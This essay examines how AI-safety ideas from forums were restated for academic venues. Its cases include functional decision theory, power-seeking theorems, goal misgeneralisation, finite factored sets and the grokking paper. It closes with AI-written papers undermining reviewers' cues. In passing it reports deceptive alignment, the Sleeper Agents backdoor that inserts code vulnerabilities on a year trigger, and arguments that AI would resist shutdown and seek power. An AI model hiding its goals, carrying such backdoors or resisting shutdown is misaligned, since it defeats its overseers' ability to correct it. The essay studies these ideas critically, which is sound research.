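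They differ most in the examples they argue from. Yudkowsky and Soares began with Newcomb's problem, on which philosophers have been divided for decades. Levinstein and Soares conceded that it couldn't decide the question and looked for cases where they expected more agreement. In one of these, Death on Olympus, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already chosen where to wait by predicting where you will go. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where dying at least gets you a conversation with the gods. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives these values in dollars:

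| You go to | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is worth less than either city wherever Death is waiting, so a CDT agent never climbs it. But Death predicts perfectly, so she dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever she decides to go, so she climbs Olympus and gets 500. Not everyone will find this decisive, because the case has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz wrote that he knew of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict.

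Levinstein and Soares also made the theory easier for decision theorists to place. They set out the three theories as one formula with a single part changed. In each case the agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected value, adding up over every possible state of the world *s*:

- EDT: sum of P(s | a) × value of a in s
- CDT: sum of P(s | do(act = a)) × value of a in s
- FDT: sum of P(s | do(procedure outputs a)) × value of a in s

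The word "do" means the agent imagines setting one thing and lets only what depends on it change. A reader who knows the CDT formula has only one new step to learn. In this version, the agent also considers only what would happen if the procedure gave a different output, as Schwarz recommended. Levinstein and Soares discussed the leading recent work on CDT in detail and named Gauthier among their forerunners, though they didn't cite Fisher.

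They did not fix everything Schwarz had complained about. They admitted that nobody yet had a full theory of the impossible suppositions, but argued that the right answers were clear in the cases they discussed. They also kept the word "outperform" in the abstract. A leading journal still published their paper on FDT. Unlike the manuscript's abstract, the published one does not call the counterexamples to EDT and CDT "fatal" or mention that FDT is incomplete.

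Levinstein's knowledge of the literature probably mattered more than his standing. The manuscript leaves out the authors' names and hides citations to their own work, presumably for anonymous review. However, a referee who searched for the theory would have found *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), a version they had already presented at a workshop under their own names.

### What the journal version of FDT left out

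The journal version omits the $1 blackmail case and the variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) leaves $1,000 behind even though she can see the million in the other box. Levinstein and Soares kept only one blackmail case, in which agents following causal decision theory (CDT) also refuse to pay. They mentioned in a footnote that their favoured version of FDT differs from CDT in "a few more important" ways, which they left for elsewhere.

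Critics have kept arguing about the omitted cases. Schwarz added the case of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows fatherhood would make him miserable, and he has reason to think his own father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that such cases are logically impossible if everyone's predictions are perfect. Schwarz replied that he meant reliable but fallible predictors, which makes the cases possible.

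The journal version also left out the theory's purpose. MIRI wanted a decision theory for artificial agents, which the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* never mentions. Kocurek explains why this matters in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Most people don't know exactly which procedure they follow, so when they ask what would happen if their procedure gave a different output, they can imagine having a different procedure, which is possible. Supposing that the same procedure gives a different output is impossible, and this supposition is hard to avoid only for an agent that is certain which procedure it follows, such as an AI that can read its own source code. How to handle such suppositions is the theory's main open problem, so that problem matters most for the agents that the journal version left out.

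Kocurek, a philosopher, takes the work seriously enough to propose ways of solving the problem even though he prefers CDT, but he cites the rejected paper alongside the published one. Other writers have also gone back to Yudkowsky and Soares. The philosopher William MacAskill observed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many in the rationality community took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. He had also read a revised version of Levinstein and Soares's paper, but directed his criticism at Yudkowsky and Soares. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also criticises Yudkowsky and Soares, and argues that FDT loses a major advantage if the predictor merely sorts people into categories. Levinstein and Soares had already discussed such a case, in which the predictor goes by eye colour and an FDT agent takes both boxes.

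Computer scientists restated FDT again in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which separates two choices that FDT combines. The first is whether to reason evidentially, causally or functionally, and the second is whether to take account of earlier observations when choosing. Combining the options gives six theories, so critics can reject FDT's advice about transparent boxes without rejecting functional reasoning.

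The two communities may also be asking different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that LessWrong's decision theorists are attempting something different from academic ones. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might choose a decision rule by how well an agent would do over its lifetime, though he doubts that FDT would always win even then. He doesn't think lifetime performance shows which act is rational once you are being blackmailed. If the two sides disagree about which question to ask, better wording can make that clear but can't settle it.

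### Instrumental convergence as a theorem

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case for what is now called instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. His argument was informal and drew on the economic idea of a rational agent.

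In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a related result about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They used the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of where each action leads, and the reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

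For example, suppose a robot can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or 75%. If the robot could choose among 99 final states by staying on, that would be optimal in 99% of the assignments. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct for this to hold, because staying on gives it more ways to get a high reward.

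Turner and colleagues defined a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the robot stays in whichever final state it reaches, a state that leads to three final states has a power of 3/4, while one that leads to a single final state has a power of 1/2.

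Restating the ideas in academic terms gave machine learning researchers a paper they could cite. One person in the field reported often referring DeepMind researchers to it, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference for them than Omohundro's. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already presented a formal treatment of instrumental goals at a 2016 workshop, which the preprint, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), cites. But Turner and colleagues had a more familiar model, general theorems and a place at a leading conference. They were also partly insiders, funded by AI safety organisations and, in several cases, supported by Russell's centre at Berkeley.

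The choice of words changed what readers took from the idea. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or in Bostrom's 2012 paper on the subject, although one can describe resources and self-preservation as forms of power. In an online discussion of the theorems, one reader suggested that the headline for much the same mathematics could be that optimal policies tend to avoid irreversible changes, which sounds like good news about AI.

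The theorems are also weaker than the claim they are often used to support. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and they usually can't observe the full state of the world. Turner and colleagues warned in their conclusion that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. One forum critic still feared that people would read the title as a proof of a central argument for AI risk. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses the gap between the theorems and the argument for existential risk, which requires AI systems to seek enough power to disempower humanity. That is much more power than they need to keep a few options open.

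Turner came to share some of these doubts. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI, because reward shapes a system during training but need not become the trained system's goal. He added disclaimers to the paper and admitted that a forum critic who had made this point earlier was right. The counterargument is that many training methods provably approach an optimal policy if they run long enough, so anyone whose system would be dangerous with an optimal policy should be able to explain why training will stop at a safe point.

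In a sequel at NeurIPS in 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. Their result covers agents that settle for "good enough" and agents that choose partly at random, as long as changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent. Turner thought this paper was better for explaining the concern to machine learning researchers, but he hesitated to share it because he had come to distrust the usual picture of AI systems as maximising a utility function. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity unless somebody gave them a large-scale task.

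Turner's theorems made the idea precise enough for him and others to see where it fell short. They also made it easier to misuse, because people can cite a theorem's title without stating its assumptions.

### From mesa-optimisation to goal misgeneralisation

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), published as a series of forum posts and as a preprint. Training searches for a system that scores well on some objective. Hubinger's group argued that this system may itself search for plans that score well on an objective of its own. They compared this to evolution, which favoured people who had more children but produced people with many other aims, some of whom use contraception.

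The worst case they described is deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective realises that it is in training and behaves well so that nobody changes it. They supported all this with argument and analogy, and had no experiments.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2022), Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and colleagues kept the part that people could observe. They trained agents to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Another agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. After they moved the cheese, the agent still tended to go to the corner.

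Machine learning researchers already studied systems that fail in situations unlike their training. Langosco and colleagues could therefore present their finding as a new kind of this failure, in which a system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A reader could accept the finding without believing that the agent contained a search process or that future AI might kill anyone.

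The restatement leaves out what happens inside the system. An agent that has only learned to run right would behave like one that wants to reach the right-hand wall and plans how to get there. The difference hardly matters in a video game, but it matters a great deal to Hubinger's argument, because an agent with a fixed habit can't plan to deceive its trainers.

Other researchers could return to that question because they had a trained agent to examine. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues looked inside the maze network and found several parts that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in these parts, they could partly control where the agent went. The agent seemed to have several goals that applied in different situations, which doesn't match the original idea of a single inner objective.

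Hubinger also returned to deception, this time with experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers had trained it in deliberately, so the experiment tested whether such deception would last, not whether it would arise by itself.

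### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, introduced finite factored sets on LessWrong in 2021. He wanted to infer from data alone which variables come first in time, without choosing the variables in advance.

Suppose a sender transmits a digit that is 1 in 90% of cases, and noise flips 10% of digits at random. Someone who has only the two unlabeled lists, sent and received, can calculate how often they disagree. They disagree equally often whether the sent digit is 0 or 1. But they disagree half the time when the received digit is 0, and only about 1% of the time when it is 1. Under Garrabrant's method, this pattern implies that the sent digit came first. A standard causal graph containing only the two digits fits the data equally well with its arrow pointing either way.

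In his framework, independent choices called factors together determine every possible outcome, as rank and suit determine a playing card. The "history" of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factors, and one comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

Garrabrant and five co-authors restated this work in *Factored Space Models* (2024), a preprint. They began with causal graphs, which their readers already used, and the known problem that these graphs work badly when some variables fully determine others, as the pixels of a picture determine the position of an object in it. They replaced "orthogonality" with "structural independence" and presented their main theorem as a generalisation of a standard result about causal graphs. The 2021 work already contained the core of that theorem. Inferring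 time was in the title of Garrabrant's original paper but doesn't appear in the new abstract.

This pair comes closest to changing only the presentation, because the lead author and the central theorem stayed the same. A comparison of how specialists in causality received the two versions would be a good test of the effect of wording, but nobody seems to have made one.

### A paper that kept the warning

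An academic version of a safety idea can keep the alarming claim. Richard Ngo published a series of forum essays on the risks of advanced AI in 2020 and later wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. They argued that AI systems trained like today's could learn to deceive people for reward, acquire goals that conflict with human interests and seek power to achieve them.

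ICLR accepted "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" for its 2024 conference. Richard Ngo and his co-authors had tied each step of their argument to current training methods and reviewed the early evidence for it, so readers could dispute the steps separately. ChatGPT had also made the subject respectable by then, and the same paper might have fared worse three years earlier.

### When academics adopt the outsiders' word

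Researchers who don't restate their work in academic terms can miss what others have already done. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers had studied how language models work internally for years before a separate group from the AI safety community began calling similar work "mechanistic interpretability", so the NLP researchers complain that the newcomers reinvent existing methods.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe traced the split in their 2024 paper *Mechanistic?* and found four meanings of "mechanistic". In its strictest technical sense, the word describes research that makes causal claims about how a model works. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also refer to the community that grew up around the term, or to interpretability research as a whole. A newcomer who searches only for "mechanistic" work may therefore find one community's papers and miss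 older studies of the same question.

Reinvention can be hard to tell from progress. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues split the lists of numbers that represent words into many components, only a few of them active at once, and found that people could interpret the components more easily than the original lists. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used a related method on the internal activity of language models. The later work resembles the earlier, but it dealt with a different kind of object and drew openly on older research into sparse representations, so the resemblance doesn't by itself show that anyone wasted their time.

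In this case, academics eventually adopted the outsiders' term. Saphra and Wiegreffe explained why some in their field had embraced it: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also attributed the surge of interest to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics accept unfamiliar vocabulary much more readily when the people who use it can offer jobs, money and students.

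### How much did the wording matter?

The restatements changed several things at once:

| Restated version | New argument or evidence | Authors in common with the original | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Soares | New cases against CDT | Soares | *The Journal of Philosophy* |
| Turner and colleagues | Theorems about reinforcement learning | None | NeurIPS |
| Langosco and colleagues | Experiments with trained agents | None | ICML |
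| Garrabrant and colleagues | Links to causal graphs | Garrabrant | Preprint |

Wording explains little of the difference between Omohundro's paper and Turner's, or between Hubinger's and Langosco's. Turner's paper added theorems and Langosco's added experiments. Rewriting the originals in academic prose would not have supplied either. In the pilot survey, machine learning researchers asked for empirical evidence, and of these four papers only Langosco's supplied any.

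The two FDT papers are a closer comparison because they share an author and most of a theory, and came out at about the same time. Even there, Schwarz objected mostly to the argument. Clearer wording would have fixed the confusion between what you do and what FDT recommends, and perhaps the loose use of "outperforms", but it wouldn't have supplied the missing literature or corrected the mistakes about EDT and CDT. Vocabulary and substance are also hard to separate, since Levinstein probably knew which terms to use for the same reason he knew which papers to discuss.

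Langosco's team came closest to changing only the name. In 2021 they had posted an earlier version of their paper, with many of the same experiments, under the title *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers, including a group at DeepMind, soon took up the newer term, "goal misgeneralisation". It describes the failure in words that machine learning researchers already used, whereas "objective robustness" could mean several things. But the team had also revised the paper, and ICML had accepted it, so the wording can't be the only reason the term spread.

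All these ideas also had supporters willing to spend months on a new version, which people are more likely to do for an idea they already think is good. Restatements that no journal or conference accepted are much harder to find, though Grassmann's second book is one example.

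## How can an outsider restate a theory so that it is read?

Most of the successful restatements were written by people who already knew the readers' literature. Someone without that background can still do much of the same work in seven steps. Nobody has tested the steps as a set, and they can't correct a wrong theory, but each addresses a problem that stopped readers in earlier cases.

Suppose a retired auditor has a theory about AI systems that check other AI systems' answers. She claims that adding checkers soon stops helping, because systems trained on the same material overlook the same mistakes. She has explained this in 80 pages, using terms she made up.

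### Readers first, then words

The auditor should begin by choosing one readership, because readers in different fields use different terms and want different evidence. Reliability engineers, who study how machines fail, would call her subject common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several backups at once. Machine learning researchers would call it correlated errors. If she writes for both, she has to explain each group's basics to the other. She chooses machine learning researchers because they can test her claim on real systems. It also helps if the readers already want an answer. Mathematicians had wanted a theorem like Zhang's for years, but few felt a need for Grassmann's new subject.

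Next she should find the nearest existing concept and read the research on it herself. To find the concept, she can describe her idea in plain words to a librarian, a student in the field or a language model and ask what people call it. Starting from a known concept gives her readers something familiar, and reading the research may show her that somebody has already published or refuted her idea. A specialist can spot missing related work in minutes, and Schwarz faulted Yudkowsky and Soares for not mentioning similar proposals.

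Her third step is to list her own terms beside the standard ones and mark how well each pair matches, because switching to a standard term can change her claim without her noticing.

| Her term | What she means | Nearest standard term | Match | What she writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | A model that checks another model's answer | Verifier | Exact | "Verifier" |
| Bench | A group of witnesses, any one of which can block an answer | Ensemble | Partial: an ensemble usually votes or averages | "An ensemble of verifiers that must all approve" |
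| Kinship | Shared training material that makes witnesses miss the same mistakes | Correlated errors | Partial: errors can be correlated for other reasons | "Correlated errors caused by shared training data" |
| Blind floor | The share of mistakes that no additional witness would catch | None | No equivalent | A symbol, q, defined once |
| Empty consensus | Every witness approves a wrong answer, though none has communicated with another | Collusion | Misleading: collusion implies coordination | "Empty consensus", defined at first use |

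She can drop most of her vocabulary, but she has to keep "empty consensus", because replacing it with "collusion" would change her theory. Someone worried about collusion would stop the verifiers from communicating, but in her theory they never communicated, so this would achieve nothing. She should define the term in one sentence and say why it isn't collusion. Readers can cope with one or two new terms if the definitions are on the same page. Christiano couldn't find a definition of Landry's "IM triple" anywhere in the essay.

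### One result, and what would refute it

The fourth step is to isolate one result that a specialist can check in an hour. A busy reader can then judge the work by its content without first deciding whether to trust the author. The core of the auditor's theory fits on one line. Suppose a share q of mistakes is invisible to every verifier, and each verifier independently misses a fraction m of the rest. The chance that n verifiers all miss a mistake is

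q + (1 − q)mⁿ

Suppose each verifier misses 10% of mistakes. If they err independently, q is zero, and five verifiers will all miss only one mistake in 100,000. But if none of them can detect half of the mistakes that each one misses, q is 5% and m is about 5.3%, so five verifiers will all miss about one mistake in 20.

She can test this by giving five verifiers 1,000 wrong answers. If the verifiers err independently, almost certainly none of the answers will get past all five, whereas her theory predicts that about 50 will. Under her theory, the first verifier would let through 100 answers, the second would cut that to about 53, and the other three would catch only about three more. If she publishes the answers and verdicts, readers can check the count themselves.

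Fifth, she should state what would refute the theory. If hardly any wrong answers got past all five verifiers, she would be wrong about those verifiers. If about 50 did, she still wouldn't have shown that shared training was the reason, because some mistakes may be hard to spot. She should therefore also predict that equally accurate verifiers trained on different material will miss fewer mistakes in common. If they don't, her explanation fails even though the errors are correlated. Critics will then know what to attack, which Ellen and Landry's readers had to work out for themselves.

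### Somebody who knows both languages

Before submitting anything, she should ask someone who knows both vocabularies to read it. She has used her own terms for so long that she can't tell which ones are obscure. A machine learning researcher who has never seen them can tell her that a sentence is unclear, but not whether the translation has changed her claim. She could ask the reader who knows both vocabularies to explain the main claim and name one way it might fail. If that reader describes collusion, she needs a better definition.

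This is probably the hardest step for someone without contacts. Outsiders could copy the approach of the commenter under Krueger's post who reached neuroscientists directly. When his posts discussed a particular scientist's research, he sometimes e-mailed that scientist to ask for comments before publishing. People have an obvious reason to read about their own work. The auditor could send the table and the count of wrong answers, with one specific question, to someone whose paper on correlated errors she discusses. That person would have much less to read than 80 pages.

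Once the outsider knows what kind of result she has, the last step is to choose a venue and follow its format. Royen's experience suggests that an unknown author benefits from a venue where an editor has to find reviewers. The format matters too because, in Hobbhahn's experience, a preprint gets attention that a blog post doesn't.

### From rejected blog post to conference paper

Neel Nanda's work on grokking went through most of these steps, though not in this order. Researchers at OpenAI had found that a small neural network trained on arithmetic first memorises the examples it has seen, then much later abruptly starts to get new ones right. They called this "grokking", from a slang word for understanding something deeply. Even this accepted term can mislead. In the comments on *Paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, a reader complained that a later paper seemed to use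 the term backwards, with "grokking" for the delay and "de-grokking" for learning to handle new examples.

Nanda had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier and was doing independent research (Nanda, *Interlude*). He was well connected in AI safety but had no academic post. On 15 August, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum, describing how one such network works. The post took an estimated 43 minutes to read and came with an online notebook of code and interactive graphs.

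Their network added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda found that the network had learned to place each number on a circle and add by rotating. To score a possible answer c to the sum a + b, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)) for several speeds of rotation w. The cosine equals 1 when c is right. At any single speed, some wrong answers also give a cosine close to 1, but which ones do depends on the speed, so when the network adds up the cosines, the right answer gets the highest total.

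Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. The moderators rejected it because they didn't accept blog posts. One commenter said that an arXiv moderator had apparently liked the content and that the format was probably a large part of the problem. Nanda paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX. The moderators rejected that version too, without giving a reason. He thought this was fair enough, given how many submissions they must get, and he gave up for the time being.

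arXiv later accepted a heavily revised version, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. ICLR also accepted the paper, ranked it in the top 25% and gave Nanda and colleagues an oral presentation. The new version differed from the post in at least four ways.

The first change was to the question. In the post, Nanda had mainly argued that grokking is closely related to "phase changes", sudden improvements during training. The paper opens with why networks suddenly acquire new abilities as they grow or train for longer, a question that more machine learning researchers were asking. Its answer uses progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden jump and are causally linked to it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces this concept to Barak and others' 2022 study of a different learning problem, which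 Nanda's post had already listed among places to look for phase changes. Jacob Steinhardt, who joined as a co-author, suggested building the paper around progress measures.

Nanda and colleagues also defined their measurements more carefully. The network relied on five speeds of rotation, so they could measure how well it did using only those speeds and how well it did without them. These two measures showed that the network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, while its results on new examples hardly changed. Those results improved sharply only as the network got rid of what it had memorised, which took until about pass 14,000.

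The revised version contained more checks. In the post, Nanda said he had looked at several networks, but not exhaustively, and had used only one technique to discourage memorising. For the paper, the team varied the random starting point, the network's design and the size of the clock, and tried two other techniques to discourage memorising. Grokking occurred with one of these in all three runs at the settings they chose, but never with the other. When they removed everything from the network's output except the parts it used according to their explanation, its error fell by 70%.

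Finally, they moved much of the speculation about why grokking happens into an appendix. The post had closed with thoughts on what the results meant for AI alignment, while the paper's main text mentions AI risk only briefly. Nanda regretted losing some of the more interesting speculation from the main text, but other researchers still found it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* cites the appendix as one of the recent explanations of grokking.

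Two co-authors from Berkeley made much of this possible. Lawrence Chan, who also worked on Ngo's paper about alignment and deep learning, helped with the framing and technical writing and ran many of the extra checks. Steinhardt had written the posts that machine learning researchers liked best in the pilot survey. Both knew the language of AI safety and the language of the conference. Few outsiders could recruit two such co-authors. Nanda was probably able to because of his background.

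The framing, evidence, format and list of authors had all changed, so it is impossible to tell which change persuaded arXiv. But the LaTeX version shows that a better format wasn't enough by itself. Berkeley's name should have mattered less at ICLR, which hides authors' identities from reviewers, although some reviewers may have recognised the widely read post.

### How the grokking paper was received

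In a later review posted under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that peer review had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, largely thanks to Chan. It had also made the work more respectable and easier to cite. He found academic conventions tedious and said Chan had done almost all the work of meeting them. He credited academic publication with less than half of the work's benefit to the field, and thought far more people had learned of the work because it went viral on Twitter, where it got about 300,000 views.

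The paper had over 100 citations in less than a year, but Nanda discounted many of them because people were citing it only to show that the field existed. Other signs that people used the paper are more convincing. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, describes replicating the results for an optional part of a course, and Kolber (2025), in *Grokking*, covered the paper in slides at Heidelberg University. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

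The central result is also quick to check. *Grokking on modular addition* provides code for repeating the experiment and reports that training the network and plotting its circles takes about 21 minutes on one graphics processor that anyone can rent. A sceptic can see the sudden jump and the circles in under an hour, though checking the whole explanation takes longer.

Nanda thought he had chosen the problem well, partly by accident. People already cared about grokking for reasons unrelated to his methods, and the network was small enough to understand completely. He also warned that people overrated the results, because many of his techniques work only for this kind of arithmetic. An outsider may face the same trade-off, since the easiest part of a theory to check may not be the most important.

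### What a conversion costs

A few people have reported how long it took them to turn forum posts into papers. Issa Rice wrote a post on why people work on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal AI would reason and decide, then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. His co-author, David Manheim, estimated his own time at another 20 to 60 hours and was surprised by the total, which he put at nearly 150.

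| Original | Work on the original | Work on the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's post on agent foundations | Probably under 20 hours of writing, after much reading and thinking for a larger project | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus an estimated 20–60 by Manheim |
| Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it | Well under 300 hours, after much longer thought and discussion | About 100 hours, shared among several people |
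| A large project modelling AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, costing about $2,000 |

Converting Rice's post took roughly three or four weeks of full-time work. Manheim thought much of that work had improved the content, because it went into extra writing, figures and citations. He saw no such benefit in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and drawing software. An author short of time should therefore add the explanation and citations herself and, if she can afford it, pay someone else to do the typesetting.

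By 2022 the paper on Goodhart's law had received about 57 citations, seven of them in its first year. Rice and Manheim's paper attracted less attention than more technical work, but Manheim valued having an authoritative version of the arguments to refer people to.

Dan Hendrycks recommended a high bar for arXiv in the same discussion. As a rule of thumb, he thought a post whose content took less than 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go there, and a person's first research project usually wouldn't be good enough. He said moderators had warned some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. He advised authors to follow the format of a standard machine learning conference and not to rely on automatic conversion. He suggested putting philosophical pieces in arXiv's computers and society section, and deep learning papers in the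 specialist sections for machine learning, vision or language, not only in the general AI section.

His figure of 300 hours is only a guide. Rice and Manheim seem to have spent less, even counting the conversion. The project modelling AI risk got onto arXiv without LaTeX and with screenshots for diagrams, but moderators rejected a long series on brain-like AI that its author had paid someone to typeset. They gave no reason. The author suspected the single-column layout, the casual tone with funny pictures or the unusual mix of subjects, and posted the series on another repository. All these cases predate arXiv's latest rules, so newcomers should check those first.

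### Papers or posts?

The main objection to converting posts is that the time would be better spent on research. The commenter who e-mailed neuroscientists raised it under Krueger's post, arguing that a blog post written in machine learning terms would probably reach about as many people in that field as a conference paper, with far less effort. Authors who wanted something citable could put a preprint on arXiv and skip peer review. He also expected researchers who belong to both communities to pass good ideas on. And he warned that academic rewards can distract people from real progress, for instance by tempting them to exaggerate a result's originality or split it into several papers.

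Krueger suggested that funders make their support conditional on work that academics could read. Another commenter pointed out that thousands of researchers already have funding on such terms, and asked what a dozen more would add. The reply was that those thousands aren't funded to work on the right problems.

The best reply to the main objection is that an author does all the work of writing clearly but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors tend to do less of it than would be best for the field. Authors can also overestimate their progress if they never face reviewers, who may quickly show that an idea is incomplete or already published. And some people will never see a forum post. A consultant who had summarised evidence for governments and companies said that such summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or a publication repository didn't list.

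Which side is right depends on who is writing. A forum writer with many readers who spends a month on a paper gives up research that people would have used. An outsider whose posts nobody reads loses much less, provided the theory is worth the month. She can find out whether it is by first producing the table, the checkable result and the possible refutation, which might take her a week or two. If a specialist then tells her that the result is wrong or already known, she has avoided 100 hours of formatting.

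The other objection is that people who choose arguments for their persuasiveness can lose track of whether the arguments are true. It came up when readers discussed the pilot survey of machine learning researchers. One reader suggested starting with claims that researchers would find uncontroversial, which might make them more open to arguments about extinction months later. This alarmed another reader, because the same method would work just as well for a false conclusion. The first reader replied that he had never proposed saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for people who disagreed with him to do the same to him. Getting people to think about a topic also leaves them free to reject his conclusion.

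That reply is reasonable for choosing where to begin, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. If an author tries ten versions and keeps the one readers like best, she has learned about her readers rather than her theory, since Eriksson's meaningless equation also impressed people.

It is better to judge a change by whether it makes mistakes easier to find. Defining a term, citing a rival and stating what would refute the theory all do this. Replacing "empty consensus" with "collusion" doesn't, even though it might attract more readers, because they would then be checking a claim the auditor never made. Leaving things out can also make mistakes harder to find. The published paper on functional decision theory, for example, omitted some of the theory's most disputed advice. The auditor can guard against this by linking to her full 80 pages and listing the claims that her short paper doesn't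 defend.

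## How can unknown authors be screened when AI can write papers?

A language model can now put the retired auditor's 80 pages into conference format in an afternoon, with an abstract and the field's usual terms, saving most of the hours people used to spend turning a post into a paper. It can do the same for a theory with no substance, so readers learn much less from a paper being well presented.

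Fluent prose and correct format used to be useful cues because they took effort. People who could write like machine learning researchers had usually spent years reading machine learning papers, and few people with a worthless theory would go to that trouble. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a 2026 post by the forum's moderators, one reader called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" and said language models greatly reduce or destroy it.

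Suppose the researcher in the earlier worked example uses polished prose as her cue, and it appears in 80% of good theories and 5% of bad ones. If language models raise the share of bad theories with polished prose to 50%, she has to read about 100 of her 200 theories instead of about 11.

| Cue | Hours per good outsider theory, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Polished prose (passes 80% of good work) | 155 | 1,275 |
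| Known name or institution (passes 40% of good work by outsiders) | 300 | 300 |

Before AI could write papers, the reader did better to judge submissions by their prose. Now judging by names saves her a great deal of time, even if she is no more prejudiced than before, but it lowers a good outsider's chance of a full reading from 80% to 40%. AI also makes papers easier to write, so she receives more of them. If the number of bad theories doubles, she spends about 590 hours per good theory when judging by names and about 2,500 when judging by prose.

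### Evidence that polished writing has lost its value

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used changes in word frequencies to estimate the share of scientific text that language models had altered. By September 2024, the estimated share had reached 22% for computer science papers and 9% for mathematics papers.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how LLM use affected the number of papers and what can be inferred from their style. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv and SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. To learn what AI-assisted writing looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals.

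After their abstracts first showed signs of AI help, researchers posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar researchers whose abstracts showed none. This comparison left out core AI research, where the number of papers was growing quickly anyway. The increase was largest for people who probably write English as a second language. For researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, it ranged from 43% to 89%, depending on the archive.

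Kusumegi and colleagues also scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers with no sign of AI help, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

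This doesn't show that AI help makes a paper worse, because the method misses authors who heavily edit a model's output, so the AI-assisted group probably contains more than its share of careless people. The data also predate much better models, whose prose is harder to recognise. But whatever the reason for the reversal, readers can no longer treat sophisticated writing as a good sign.

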